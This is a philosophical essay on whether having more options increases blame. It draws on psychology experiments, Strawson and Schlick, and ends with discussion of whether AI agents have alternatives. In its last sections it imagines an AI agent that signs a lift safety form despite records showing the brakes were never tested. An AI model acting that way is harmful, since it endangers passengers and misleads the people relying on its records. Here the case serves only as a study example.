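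Picking green instead of yellow couldn't have improved anyone's chances, yet having picked a colour cost the losers money. Neither the best-alternative claim nor a threshold claim that requires a suitable alternative can explain this. A very low threshold fits better, on which a person is answerable as long as she could have done something else that would have turned out better for her. Most of the effect came from spectators who had voted for one of Norway's two right-wing parties. The average inequality they allowed rose from 0.21 in the base version to 0.46 when there was a choice, while the rise among the other spectators was much smaller and not statistically significant.

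However, Cappelen and colleagues measured who had to bear a loss, and Scanlon's work gives reasons to distinguish that from blame. A worker who guesses green has done nothing wrong. A spectator might leave her with the loss because she took part in choosing the bet, without thinking less of her.

In *Choice making and difference making in the perception of control*, Gural tested the effects of having a choice and making a difference separately. She asked 291 students to imagine being someone involved in a negative event. Some read that they could choose between two actions, and others that they could in practice take only one. Some read that their action affected whether the event occurred, and others that it did not. Having a choice had no effect on the ratings, but making a difference raised ratings of control. Because Gural reports this effect for control, it doesn't show that making a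 difference increases blame.

Her result for choice seems to conflict with Turri's, but his participants judged other people who literally could not have acted otherwise. Being restricted "in practice" may have seemed a weaker obstacle, and people who imagine themselves in a story may judge differently from observers.

### Acting under orders

Felt responsibility can also fall sharply when the number of options stays the same. In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) tested women in groups of three who took turns as commander, agent and victim. The agent had two keys. One gave the victim a painful electric shock and earned the agent five cents, and the other did neither. Sometimes the agent was free to decide, and sometimes the commander told her which key to press. Participants later rated, as a percentage, how responsible they had felt.

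In the first experiment, agents reported feeling 89% responsible when free to choose and 41% when following orders. In the second, an instruction appeared on the agent's screen in every condition, but free agents could ignore it. They felt 83% responsible, compared with 37% when they had to obey. In a third condition, the commander pressed a key but a random process determined which instruction appeared. Agents who obeyed those instructions felt 36% responsible, so the drop didn't depend on whether another person had chosen the shock.

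The ordered agents could still have pressed the other key, so the counting claim can't explain why they felt less responsible. According to the actual-causes claim, they felt less responsible because the order moved them to press the key. A defender of the best-alternative claim could answer that the order worsened their alternative by making it more awkward to disobey, though the experiment attached no penalty to disobeying. In any case, the ratings only show how responsible about thirty women in each experiment felt. A victim might well disagree with an agent who felt only 37% responsible, and people often reject the excuse "I was following orders".

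### Options and replacements

"There were many alternatives" can mean that an agent could have acted in many ways, or that many other people could have taken her place. In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) studied how replaceable a person is. They asked people to imagine a village where building a ship takes a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor. If the village has four carpenters but only two tailors, the carpenter who helped was easier to replace than the tailor who helped. Across three experiments, people held a contributor more responsible for the finished ship the harder she was to replace.

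More replacements therefore go with less responsibility, whereas the counting claim says that more options go with more responsibility. Suppose eleven of the clerk's colleagues would each have signed the form if she had refused. She still has two options, signing and refusing, but she might try to excuse herself by saying that someone else would have signed. She would not have that excuse if she instead had eleven ways of refusing. An experiment that described only "more alternatives" could mix the two effects, which might cancel out and leave no difference to find. Wu and Gerstenberg asked only about good outcomes and causal responsibility, so the effect on blame for a bad outcome might be different.

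In a model by Petrocelli and colleagues, responsibility judgements depend on how likely it seems that the agent could have acted otherwise, multiplied by how likely it seems that the outcome would then have been different. If observers think there is a 0.5 likelihood that the clerk could have refused, and a 0.8 likelihood that refusing would have prevented the accident, the product is 0.4. Another way of refusing raises the product only if it makes refusing seem more likely or more effective.

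### Which claim the results fit

Together, the experiments give the counting claim little support. Its best evidence is the gradual rise from one button to seven in Barlas and Obhi's experiment, which measured neither responsibility nor blame. When people rated their own responsibility, having some choice mattered, but having more made no detectable difference. This fits the threshold claim, and Faas and colleagues' results suggest that the alternative has to look useful. The desert-island study indicates that the quality of the alternatives matters too, so a combination of the threshold and best-alternative claims fits most of the evidence. But judgments of the ordered agents suggest that people also care about what produced the act, and the responses of the spectators in Norway suggest that some people accept a worthless alternative as enough.

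None of these experiments varied both the number and the quality of someone's options and then asked observers how much blame she deserved. Heintz, Kovacevic and colleagues (2025) note in *The causal role of counterfactuals in responsibility ascriptions to ignorant agents* that researchers know relatively little about which alternatives lead to harsher moral judgements. Researchers could test this with the clerk's story by having separate groups read version 2 (refuse and lose the job), version 3 (an anonymous call as well) or version 4 (eleven costly refusals) and rate how blameworthy she is for signing. More blame in version 4 than in version 2 would support the counting claim, and more in version 3 than in either of the others would support the best-alternative claim.

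The story would have to state the clerk's motive, because readers might otherwise assume that a clerk who ignores eleven ways of refusing cares less than a clerk who ignores one. It would also have to say that she would lose her job whichever of the eleven she chose, or readers could reasonably suspect that one was easier than the rest.

### From judgements of blame to desert

Even if most people did blame the clerk more in version 4, she might not deserve the extra blame. Readers may have treated a long list of alternatives as a sign that one was easy. That rule usually works, but here readers had been told that none was easy. Similarly, right-wing and left-wing spectators in Norway disagreed about whether choosing a colour made a loser answerable for her loss, and finding out which group is larger wouldn't tell us which is correct.

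The captain's case also raises a problem for a common way of defending blame, which is to point out that the agent could have done something else. If disapproving of an act makes its alternatives seem more relevant, the belief that she had other options may partly result from the disapproval, and so can't independently support it. Some psychologists think people distort their judgements this way because they want someone to blame, while Phillips and colleagues think the effect is a normal part of how people reason about possibilities. Even on the second view, two observers who agree on every fact about the agent's situation could disagree about how free she was because they disapprove of her act to different degrees.

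Popular opinion still matters to the philosophical dispute because both sides appeal to common sense. Turri notes that philosophers have often assumed that whoever contradicts common sense must provide the stronger arguments. In his own results, people gave middling blame ratings to agents who had no alternative, so neither side gains that advantage on blame. Frankfurt's argument also depends on readers agreeing that Jones is responsible. Surveys can measure how widely people share such a reaction, and whether it persists when researchers change details that shouldn't matter, such as who wrote the list of options people read beforehand.

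## Agents who can be corrected but not blamed

The clerk is someone people could sensibly blame in all four versions of her story. Suppose a two-year-old with a crayon wanders into her office. He can scribble on the inspection form, tear it, push it behind the radiator or leave it alone, and he scribbles on it. He has more options than the clerk in version 2, but hardly anyone would think him blameworthy for spoiling a safety record.

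His parents can still correct him. If they say "no", give him plain paper and praise what he draws on it, he will probably spoil fewer forms. He is a correctable agent, meaning that training, feedback, treatment or redesign can improve his future behaviour, whether or not he is responsible for what he does.

### The toddler argument

The toddler's case gives a short argument against treating options as enough for blame:

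1. In some situations, a toddler has as many options as a blameworthy adult.
2. The toddler isn't blameworthy for what he does there.
3. If having that many options were enough to make an agent blameworthy, the toddler would be blameworthy.
4. So having that many options isn't enough.

The first premise needs only one situation where an adult has no more options than a toddler. Adults usually do have more, and one in the clerk's office could also read the form or ring the inspector. But suppose the form lies on a table in an empty room, and anyone inside can only tear it, crumple it, sit on it or leave it alone. An adult who tears it up to hide the missing brake test is blameworthy. A toddler who tears it up because he likes the noise isn't, though he has the same four options.

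The second premise is almost uncontroversial, since young children are a standard example of agents who are exempt from blame. A tired parent can shout at the toddler without thinking he deserves it. The third premise only clarifies what "enough" means.

The argument shows that the counting claim can't hold for every agent, because ten more crayons wouldn't make the toddler even slightly blameworthy. In Tiffany's formula, his R (responsibility) is 0 however many options he has. But the counting claim says that more options mean more blame *other things equal*, and a toddler and an adult differ in much besides their options, so the argument doesn't apply to a comparison between two adults.

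The threshold and best-alternative claims have the same problem. The toddler had an excellent alternative, since he could have left the form alone without giving anything up. Both claims therefore need a separate condition on who can be blamed at all. This is less of a problem for the actual-causes claim, since many of its defenders already care about the capacities behind an act.

### Whether the toddler had real options

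One can resist the argument by denying that toddlers and animals have alternatives. Campbell (1951), in *Is Free Will A Pseudo-Problem?*, discusses a dog that runs off with the chops meant for its master's lunch. He thinks people don't hold the dog responsible because they suppose it "couldn't help it". They see the theft as a link in an unbroken chain of causes and effects, he thinks, whereas they usually believe that human choices can break such chains. If he is right, the dog had only one option in the sense that matters for blame, and so did the toddler.

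This explanation has trouble accounting for how children become open to blame, because at some age their choices would have to start breaking the causal chain. In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson calls it "grotesque" to picture childhood as a patchy emergence from determined behaviour into undetermined behaviour. Any given behaviour is either determined or not, but children become open to blame by degrees. Campbell could answer that undetermined choices become more common with age. Nothing we observe about children suggests this, though we do see their understanding grow.

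A defender of the counting claim could instead say that an act isn't a real option for an agent who can't see it as right or wrong. The toddler can make red marks or not make them, but he can't choose between spoiling a record and preserving it, since he has no idea what a record is. On this view he has no real options, so the counting claim correctly implies that he isn't to blame.

But this reply changes what "option" means. So far, an option has been anything the agent is able to do, and the toddler is able to leave the form alone. On the new definition, he gains options when he understands that spoiling the form is wrong, even if he can't make any new movements. The reply therefore implies that understanding opens him to blame, and that the number of his options depends on that understanding. *Luck Swallows Everything* notes that some compatibilists separate people from dogs in a similar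 way, by the capacity to act for reasons that one takes to be moral reasons. Once someone has that capacity, the reply gives no reason to think that twelve options make her more blameworthy than two.

The reply also has to define real options by what an agent *can* see. Otherwise, a callous adult who never considers whether signing is wrong would have no real options either, and his callousness would excuse him. So the new definition depends on reasons-responsiveness.

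### Resentment and management

Strawson's contrast between excuses and exemptions helps to classify a lack of options. He starts with "reactive attitudes", which are responses to the goodwill, ill will or indifference people show in their actions. Resentment, gratitude and forgiveness are responses to how others have treated us. Indignation is resentment on someone else's behalf, and guilt is a response to how we have treated others. A passenger who learned about the false form might resent the clerk, and a stranger who read about it might feel indignant.

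People tend to take what Strawson calls the objective attitude toward an exempt agent, and think about how to manage or train him. This attitude can include emotions such as fear, pity and some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude or forgiveness. Strawson thinks you can fight or even negotiate with someone you see entirely in this way, but can only pretend to quarrel with him.

Strawson places "They left him no alternative" among the excuses, alongside "He didn't know" and "He was pushed". He groups "He's only a child" with pleas about severe mental disorder, which he treats as reasons to suspend reactive attitudes altogether. So a lack of options can excuse someone who is otherwise open to blame, but a toddler is exempt however many options he has.

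The boundary between agents who can be blamed and those who can only be corrected is not always clear. Glover, in *Psychiatric Disorder and the Reactive Attitudes*, points out that when mental disorder excuses someone, it often does so by supporting an ordinary plea of ignorance or compulsion. For example, someone with a delusion might sincerely believe that a form was a harmless drawing. Bennett, a sympathetic commentator on Strawson, admits that he tried and failed to state precisely what makes an attitude reactive and why it conflicts with the objective attitude.

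Strawson says the two attitudes can mix. People sometimes take the objective attitude toward normal adults to escape the strains of involvement, to help with policy, or out of curiosity, though he thinks nobody can keep this up for long. A psychoanalyst suspends moral reactions to a patient, aiming to make that suspension unnecessary. Parents can't take either attitude in its pure form toward a young child, because the child is becoming capable of full relationships but isn't there yet. Their treatment of the child is a compromise that keeps shifting in one direction, as what Strawson calls "rehearsals insensibly modulate towards true performances."

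Critics worry that if responsibility depends on a community's attitudes, no one could criticise those attitudes. A village might then make its toddlers blameworthy by resenting them. Strawson answers that toddlers can't yet take part in the relationships to which resentment belongs. That would be true whatever the village felt, so his answer relies on the child's capacities as much as on anyone's attitudes.

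### Blame as a way of changing behaviour

Other philosophers start from what blame achieves. *Free Will* (Bonicalzi, 2024) explains that Moritz Schlick, a leading member of the Vienna Circle, thought the problem of free will arose from confusion about words such as "freedom". Schlick held that asking who is responsible is just asking whom to punish or reward in order to influence conduct. He thought that punishment forms motives, discouraging the wrongdoer from repeating the act and others from copying it, and that the idea of punishment as repayment for a past wrong has no place in a civilised society.

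Schlick's view explains some familiar judgements. Punishing the cashier who opens the safe at gunpoint would do little to change her future motives, because her motives weren't the problem. A remote ancestor who passed on vicious tendencies isn't the one to punish either, since his contribution is impossible to measure and he is usually out of reach.

Smart (1961) proposed a similar account in *Free-Will, Praise and Blame*. He thought that to blame someone is to grade what she did as bad and to hold her responsible for it, and that she is responsible if she would have refrained had someone given her a motive to. On this account, ten more ways of refusing would affect the clerk's responsibility only if they made it easier for a motive to change what she did.

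Scott Alexander gives a popular statement of the effects view in *Diseased thinking*, an essay on whether conditions such as obesity and alcoholism are "real" diseases. People treat that question as important because they sympathise with the sick and condemn the weak-willed. Alexander thinks that every condition is biological, including bad taste in music, and that no one deserves to suffer. But conditions differ in how much praise and condemnation can affect them. Shouting at a cancer patient won't shrink a tumour, whereas telling a lazy person to get up and work might cure the laziness. His rule is to condemn a condition if doing so reduces it enough to justify the hurt feelings, and otherwise to sympathise. The answer can vary with the person, who is condemning them and what other treatments exist.

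If someone invented a cheap pill that cured laziness more reliably than reproach does, then by Alexander's rule people should probably stop condemning the lazy, even though nothing about what lazy people do or why they do it would have changed. Alexander would accept this, because he is proposing a replacement for desert. His rule therefore doesn't address how blameworthy lazy people are.

### The difference between a clerk and a dog

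Campbell's dog is a counterexample to Schlick's test. If its master punishes it for stealing the chops, it may well leave the next lot alone. By Schlick's test, the dog is therefore a proper target of punishment and so morally responsible, but nobody thinks it is. The toddler is also a counterexample, since he learns from being told "no".

Campbell adds three kinds of case in which correctability and blame come apart:

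- People hold the dead responsible, though no one can improve a dead person's motives.
- People blame a wrongdoer less if he had a terrible upbringing, though he may be no harder to influence than anyone else.
- People might penalise a sincere but muddled man who causes harm in the name of duty, because they want him to stop, while thinking him morally admirable.

The first case is the least convincing. Blaming a dead clerk might still deter living ones, and Schlick counted deterring others among the aims of punishment. But the same answer would also support blaming someone known to be innocent, since that could deter living clerks too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that this feature of some accounts based on effects has drawn especially strong criticism. The case of the bad upbringing seems harder to answer because it concerns degrees of blame, and how easily people can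 reform someone differs from how much blame he deserves.

These cases refute Schlick only if he was describing what people ordinarily mean by responsibility, as Campbell reads him. Alexander expects most people to reject the philosophy behind his rule, so he could agree that we should scold dogs when scolding works. He would then see no deep difference between scolding a dog and blaming a clerk, only a difference in how well each works.

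R. Jay Wallace objects that accounts like Smart's leave out the attitudes involved in blame, which are directed at a particular person for a past wrong. Strawson similarly complains that describing condemnation purely as an instrument of policy leaves out "something vital". People who resent the clerk express something about how she ought to have regarded the passengers, whereas a person who raps a dog on the nose need not be expressing anything like that.

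Yet Strawson also says that the effects view is right if we modify it radically enough. He accepts that practices of blame regulate behaviour, but objects to treating them *merely* as devices for doing so. McGeer (2014) goes further and reads Strawson's own position as consequentialist, meaning that it relies on the good these practices do. So a defender of the effects view can try to describe the effects of blame in a way that explains why people don't blame dogs.

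### Blame that builds moral understanding

Kokko (2025), in *The paradox of freedom*, argues that if the basic purpose of holding people responsible is to guide behaviour, it makes sense only when they are responsive to reasons. This explains why blame is inappropriate for cancer and compulsion, but a dog also changes its behaviour when someone punishes it. To show why dogs aren't blameworthy, defenders of the effects view have to say more about what kind of guidance blame provides.

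Manuel Vargas thinks the system of praise and blame is justified by how well it makes people sensitive to moral considerations and better able to act on them. He calls this the agency cultivation model. Punishing a dog for taking chops may teach it that taking them leads to a smack, but not that the chops belonged to someone else or why that matters.

Vargas applies this justification to the system as a whole and lets the system's rules decide particular cases. Similarly, football's rule against fouls exists to make the game better, but a referee awards a penalty because someone committed a foul, whether or not the penalty improves that match. A dead clerk can therefore be blameworthy even if blaming her helps nobody, and an innocent clerk is not blameworthy even if blaming her would help. This deals with most of Campbell's cases. It leaves open whether a wrongdoer deserves blame in any sense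 beyond the rules of a useful practice, and anyone who thinks blameworthiness requires more than those rules will think Vargas has justified something else.

In her later work, McGeer argues that blame presupposes an ability to respond to moral reasons, and that this ability is something like a skill, which people acquire and keep partly because others hold them to account. Suppose a seven-year-old reads her sister's diary, and her father tells her, with disappointment, that she should have known better. She may not have fully understood that it was wrong, but he is addressing her as someone who can follow the point, and she can ask why it was wrong, complain that her sister did it first, or apologise. Through years of conversations like this, she comes to know better. She could always have left the diary shut, but now she has a reason to do so that she understands and can act on.

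The father's blame may seem unfair, because he blames her partly for lacking an understanding that she hasn't had time to acquire. Strawson's idea of rehearsal offers an answer. The father's disappointment can be milder than it would be toward an adult, and it can get stronger as she gets older. A toddler is too young even for this, because he can't yet follow the point. How well the method works is also a factual question. Some blame makes people defensive or ashamed without teaching them anything, and McGeer's argument would not support that kind.

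### Protection without desert

Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso think nobody has the kind of control over their actions needed to deserve blame or punishment simply for having done wrong. If they are right, everyone is like the toddler in this respect. Pereboom would still keep forms of blame that aim to protect potential victims, repair relationships and improve the wrongdoer's character.

Pereboom and Caruso model the treatment of dangerous offenders on quarantine. A state may confine someone with a deadly infection to protect other people, even though she caught it through no fault of her own. It may restrict her only as much as that protection requires, must treat her decently and should try to cure her. Pereboom and Caruso argue that the state may confine a violent offender on the same grounds and within the same limits, and should try to rehabilitate him. Caruso adds that public health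 is mainly about prevention, so a government that follows the model will work on causes of crime such as poverty and untreated illness.

Under this model, the company should take the clerk off safety work until she can be trusted with it. If the shock of nearly causing an accident had already cured her indifference, the company might have no reason to restrict her.

The main objection is that the model seems to allow the state to lock up people who are dangerous but have committed no crime, just as it may isolate a carrier of a deadly infection before she infects anyone. The model also seems to require the release of a murderer who poses no further threat, while someone who committed a lesser crime but can't be cured might stay confined for life. Desert, whatever its faults, protects the innocent and ties the length of a sentence to what the person did.

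Defenders reply that predictions of violence are too unreliable to justify locking up people who have done nothing. Suppose that one person in a hundred will commit a serious assault, and that a test identifies 90% of them but also flags 5% of everyone else. Out of 10,000 people, the test flags 90 who are dangerous and 495 who aren't, so about 85% of those confined would be harmless. That is a good reason not to use such a test, but a much more accurate test would weaken it, and many people would still object to confining someone for a crime she hadn't committed. Pereboom and Caruso can argue that liberty is too valuable to allow confinement for anything less than a grave threat, but they would still have to accept confining people who have done nothing in some extreme cases.

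Saul Smilansky argues that if offenders don't deserve any hardship, the state owes them compensation for confining them, and prisons would have to become so pleasant that they stopped deterring anyone. In a review of one of Smilansky's books, Lenman describes a more moderate position open to compatibilists. They can grant that luck ultimately shapes everyone's character and still have excellent reasons to keep institutions that distinguish, say, a compelled act from a willing one. One reason might be that people who know they will stay free as long as they obey the law have some control over what the state does to them, which quarantine based on danger alone would take away.

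### Four ways of responding to bad behaviour

Restriction, training, treatment and blame all have a place in dealing with people, but they require different things of the agent and change different things:

| Response | What the agent needs | What it mainly changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Nothing | The option set | Putting the form out of the toddler's reach |
| Training | The ability to learn from rewards and penalties | Dispositions | Praising him for drawing on plain paper |
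| Treatment | A condition that responds to it | Dispositions, and sometimes the option set | Therapy that enables an agoraphobic to leave the house |
| Blame | The capacity to recognise moral reasons and act on them | The agent's grasp of those reasons, or the weight she gives them | Making the clerk face what could have happened to the passengers |

Restriction changes what an agent can do without improving the agent. If a dog's owner shuts the chops in a cupboard, the dog has fewer options but wants the chops just as much. Training can improve the dog without taking away any options, so that it leaves the chops alone even when it can reach them on the table. Engineers can likewise improve a machine by retraining it without removing any of its functions.

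Treatment can both give someone more options and make them more open to blame. Suppose a compulsion forces a man to steal, and therapy frees him from it. If he then steals again for profit, he is blameworthy as he wasn't before. He has more options now, but the blame is justified because his own reasons govern what he does. Giving him more shops to steal from, or more ways to walk past them, would not have made him blameworthy while the compulsion lasted.

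Blame is unusual because it can be appropriate even if it changes nothing. On most views other than Schlick's and Alexander's, the clerk deserves reproach even if she ignores it, whereas training that doesn't alter behaviour has failed. In practice the four responses often overlap. In one meeting, a manager might reproach the clerk, take away her authority to sign forms and make her repeat a safety course.

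### Correctability and options vary independently

Moving the toddler into a larger room gives him more options but doesn't make him any quicker to learn. Six months later, in the original room, he may respond far better to "no" while having the same things within reach. So either quantity can change while the other stays fixed, and neither settles whether an agent is blameworthy:

| Agent | Options | Easy to correct? | Blameworthy? |
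|---|---|---|---|
| Toddler loose in the office | Many | Yes | No |
| Newborn who cries all night in a cot | Few | No | No |
| Clerk in version 2 whom one reproach would reform | Two | Yes | Yes |
| Rich fraudster whom neither reproach nor prison changes | Many | No | Yes |

The fraudster's case depends on why he doesn't change. If he can't grasp that other people's losses matter, he may be exempt, since Strawson counts being wholly without moral sense among the grounds for suspending resentment. But if he understands what he does to his victims, could act on that understanding, and prefers the money, Schlick's test makes him less responsible the more firmly he resists attempts to influence him, whereas most people would think his stubbornness made him worse.

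## What options an artificial system has

Suppose the lift company gives the clerk's job to an AI agent, a language model connected to the company's records and email. The agent signs the form even though the records show that no engineer tested the brakes. Most people would agree that the toddler could have left the form alone, but it is less clear what it would mean to say the agent could have refused, since a program does whatever its code and inputs make it do.

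### How a language model produces an act

A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of one) that might come next. The system draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Other software scans the text for commands in a set format, such as a command to sign a form, and carries them out.

The probabilities come from scores. If token i has the score sᵢ, its probability is

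pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over all the tokens, and T, the "temperature", is a setting outside the model. Suppose only two tokens have a real chance at the crucial step. One begins the command to sign and the other begins an email to the safety inspector, and signing scores 3 points more. At T = 1, the probability of the email is 1/(1 + e³), or about 0.05. At T = 2 it is about 0.18, and at T = 0.5 about 0.002.

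*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) describes several ways of restricting which tokens can be drawn. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the agent would always sign. Nucleus sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.95 and T = 1, signing alone exceeds the threshold, so the email has no chance. If an agent's options are whatever has some chance of happening, then an operator can add or remove options without changing the model.

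### Alternatives at the level of agents

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, holds that a person, animal or machine has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- Intentional agency: it can act toward goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: it has different courses of action it could take.
- Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

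A clerk has causal control over her signature if she would not have signed without intending to and would also have signed with that intention in similar circumstances. Someone who scrawled her name while sleepwalking would lack this control. Whether an AI agent has it depends on whether its actions vary systematically with its goals and its representations of the world, or whether only the low-level computation explains them.

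The requirement of alternatives looks hardest for a program to meet. List distinguishes two levels of description. The computer's micro-state specifies every detail of its operation, while the agent's macro-state specifies things like its beliefs and goals. Many micro-states can realise the same macro-state. Suppose the agent has information that nobody tested the brakes, and has the goals of obeying the manager and protecting passengers. Three micro-states could realise that macro-state, two of which lead the program to sign and the third to email the inspector. The macro-state therefore leaves both acts possible, although each micro-state allows only one. List thinks that alternatives in the sense relevant to free will belong to the level of agents, so a deterministic algorithm doesn't exclude them.

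List takes these alternatives seriously because explanations of what agents do presuppose them. To explain a vote, political scientists assume that the voter could choose between parties, compared them and picked one. People also ask why a self-driving car drove through a junction rather than stopping. If an explanation of this form is the best one we have for an AI system's behaviour, List thinks its success is good evidence that the system has alternatives.

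An incompatibilist will object that the agent was still in m₁, however coarsely we describe it, and only signing follows from m₁. List can reply that the same holds for the clerk if her neurons are deterministic, so by this reasoning she had no alternatives either. A tossed coin is a harder case for him. Described coarsely, it could land either way, but nobody thinks it has a choice. List can say that a coin has no goals, but then having a choice depends mainly on agency and control, and an open future at the higher level adds little by itself.

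List claims only that free will in AI systems is less far-fetched than people might expect, not that any current system has it. He denies that a chess computer has free will, even though it evaluates its possible moves against an objective. We can explain its play at least as simply with a fixed rule that takes each position to the next, so he thinks calling it a choosing agent would be over-interpretation. A chess computer playing White has twenty legal opening moves, which is more options than the clerk has in any version of her story. List's account therefore doesn't support the idea that having many available moves makes a system a choosing agent.

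List would attribute choice to a system so complex that nobody could in practice explain it any other way. This seems to make free will depend on the explainer, because a better tool for tracing the computation could take away a system's alternatives without changing the system. List can answer that the tool would only correct our evidence, but he then needs to say more about what it was evidence of. His standard has also become easier to meet, since in his 2024 draft he required that viewing a system as a choosing agent be "explanatorily indispensable", while in later versions he requires good explanatory reasons for doing so.

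Another doubt is that many AI systems act only when prompted. Sven Nyholm has argued that we should therefore describe what they do as collaboration with the people who start and supervise them. List compares such systems to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant part of the time. This seems to answer the doubt as far as alternatives are concerned, since the human clerk also signs only when somebody hands her a form.

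### Agents that plan

Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, goes further than List and argues that some existing agents have "functional free will". He discusses Voyager, a language-model agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional killer drone. Such agents combine a language model with memory, planning and execution units, so they can set goals, break them into plans and adjust their tactics after feedback. Martela argues that we need to assume both agents have goals, alternatives and control to understand and predict what they do. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he thinks this result applies broadly to the language-model agents available in 2025.

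Voyager is better evidence than a fictional drone, which behaves however its author decides. An observer might well predict Voyager's next move by supposing that it wants wood for a table. But the prediction could succeed even if Voyager could not have gathered stone instead, so Martela also needs List's argument that such explanations presuppose real alternatives. List finds Martela's approach broadly consistent with his own but dislikes the label "functional" because it suggests a lesser kind of free will. Both treat free will as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility.

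Keshet denies that language models have the kind of free will that matters for responsibility. On his account, it requires thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and the capacity to take one's acts as one's own. Someone who makes a promise, for example, can later recognise that she has broken it. A thermometer that reads 22°C in a freezing room is faulty but not mistaken, because its readings mean something only to the people who use it. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer, including "reasoning" models, which generate intermediate steps before answering. A model may produce several candidate answers and select the most frequent, but he doesn't count this as weighing reasons.

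List has a reply to the part of this argument that rests on how the models work. A description of neurons firing doesn't include reasons either, yet people have reasons. Levinstein and Herrmann, whom List cites, argue that a model trained only to predict text might develop belief-like states because accurate beliefs help with prediction. Gurnee and Tegmark found internal representations of places and dates in language models. Keshet's account of training is also incomplete, since developers commonly follow next-token prediction with reinforcement learning, which rewards some of the model's sampled outputs over others.

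Keshet's point about ownership is harder to answer. A model may have an internal map of cities, and we may be able to predict its behavior by assuming it has goals, but neither shows that it takes a signature as its own. A dog may not own its acts in Keshet's sense either, though, and it can still leave the chops alone. His argument therefore counts more against the agent's responsibility than against its having options.

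### Four counts of an agent's options

The claim that an AI agent "had many options" can mean at least four things. Suppose the signing agent has three commands: sign the form, return it unsigned, and email the inspector.

One could count every text the model might produce as an option. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, there are 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, texts of twenty tokens. Each has a probability above 0 unless the operator excludes it, but nearly all are gibberish. The human equivalent is everything a clerk could type. With fifty keys, she has about 10³⁴ sequences of twenty keystrokes, and no one would blame her more for having these options.

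A narrower count includes only outputs with a non-negligible probability. This requires a cut-off and a decision about which texts amount to the same act, as with the clerk's near-identical refusals. The agent might have fifty wordings for its email to the inspector, each with a probability of 0.001. None reaches a cut-off of 0.01, but together they make up 5% of runs. Whether a probability is negligible also depends on scale. If an act has a probability of one in a million and the agent handles ten million forms, we should expect the act about ten times. For the clerk, the comparable count is what she might realistically do, though she still has a working telephone even if she is almost certain to sign.

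A third way to count an agent's options is by its tools and permissions. A model with no way of making calls can write that it has telephoned the inspector, but it can't make the call. Permissions can also work differently for software and for people. A company can forbid the clerk to contact the inspector, but she can still do it and face the consequences. If the software blocks every message to an outside address, the agent can't send one. A written instruction not to email outsiders is more like the clerk's rule, because the agent could still break it.

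Finally, one could count the actions the agent represents as alternatives. Its written reasoning might mention signing, emailing and telephoning, even though it can't telephone, and omit returning the form, which it can do. People make both kinds of mistake too. Written reasoning is also imperfect evidence of what the agent represents, because a model can list actions that play no part in producing its output, and the output may be affected by actions it never lists.

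| What is counted | The signing agent | The human clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Possible outputs | About 10¹⁰⁰ texts of twenty tokens | Everything she could type |
| Acts with non-negligible probability | Two: sign or email | What she might realistically do |
| Actions that tools and permissions allow | Three: sign, email or return the form | What her abilities and equipment allow |
| Actions represented as alternatives | Three: sign, email or telephone | What occurs to her |

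The different counts of an agent's options can change separately. Raising the sampling temperature can make returning the form a realistic prospect without giving the agent a new tool. Disabling email removes an action, although the model may still write the email command. Mentioning the return command in the instructions may change which actions the agent represents, but the software would have carried out that command even if the instructions hadn't mentioned it.

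An option here is something the agent is able to do, so the count based on tools and permissions comes closest, provided the model can also produce the right command. The actions an agent represents also matter, because not knowing about an option can excuse an agent for not taking it. The clerk wasn't to blame for not using a key combination she had never heard of, and an AI agent could likewise have a working command that nothing in its training or instructions describes.

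### Adding options to the question

*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* tests what happens when a model has more options. Its MoralAltDataset contains 307 dilemmas. A person faces a moral conflict in 156 of them, which are drawn from film plots, and an AI system does in the other 151. Each dilemma starts with two options. The researchers added a compromise, which keeps an important aim from each side, and a "reframed" option, which changes the terms of the conflict, for example by bringing in someone whose interests both original options ignored.

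Fifteen models chose from two options and then from four, and so did separate groups of human participants. With four options, the participants and most of the models picked the compromise most often. Random token sampling is unlikely to explain the shift, because most models ran at temperature 0, which amounts to greedy decoding, and the researchers shuffled the options and took a majority vote over five versions of the question.

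The dataset also provides a check on whether the number of options or their content matters. People wrote the extra options for 164 dilemmas, and GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in 2025, wrote them for the other 143. Human participants chose one of the added options 60.4% of the time when people had written them and 62.2% when GPT-5 had. For the models, the average rates were 41.0% and 82.0%. Picking at random would give 50%, so the models chose the human-written additions less often than chance and GPT-5's far more often. Every dilemma had four options, so their number can't explain the difference. The explanation might lie in the options or in the dilemmas themselves, since no dilemma had additions from both sources.

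The original question favoured compromises because it asked for an answer that was ethical, feasible and likely to resolve the conflict. With a neutral wording, the share of added options that Claude Opus 4.5 chose fell from 66.1% to 53.4%, and GPT-4o's fell from 56.0% to 46.3%.

To test the counting claim, the study would need a version that adds two duplicates, or two worse options, to the original pair. It also changed two of the four counts at once. The models had to answer with a letter, so adding a compromise changed both the options they were told they had and the answers they were allowed to give. A model restricted to two letters may still have been able to devise a third option. Thirteen models wrote 4,264 alternatives when the researchers asked for them. Similarly, a manager who tells the signing agent to "sign or return the form" may keep it from considering the email, even though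 the email command works.

### Running the agent again

Nobody can put a person back in exactly the same situation to see whether she would act differently, but this looks easy with an AI agent. Suppose an engineer gives an agent the same form and the same records 100 times, and it signs the form in 95 runs and emails the inspector in five. This may seem to show that the agent could have sent the email in each of the 95 runs.

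But computers usually draw tokens with a pseudo-random number generator, which calculates its numbers from a starting value called a seed. If the engineer restores the seed as well, and nothing else in the computation varies, the agent does the same thing every time. The hundred runs therefore shared an input but not a complete state. They illustrate List's alternatives, with one macro-state, several micro-states and two different acts. They don't meet the incompatibilist's requirement of two possible futures from one complete state. A truly random source could meet it, but as Keshet argues, randomness doesn't make an act the agent's own.

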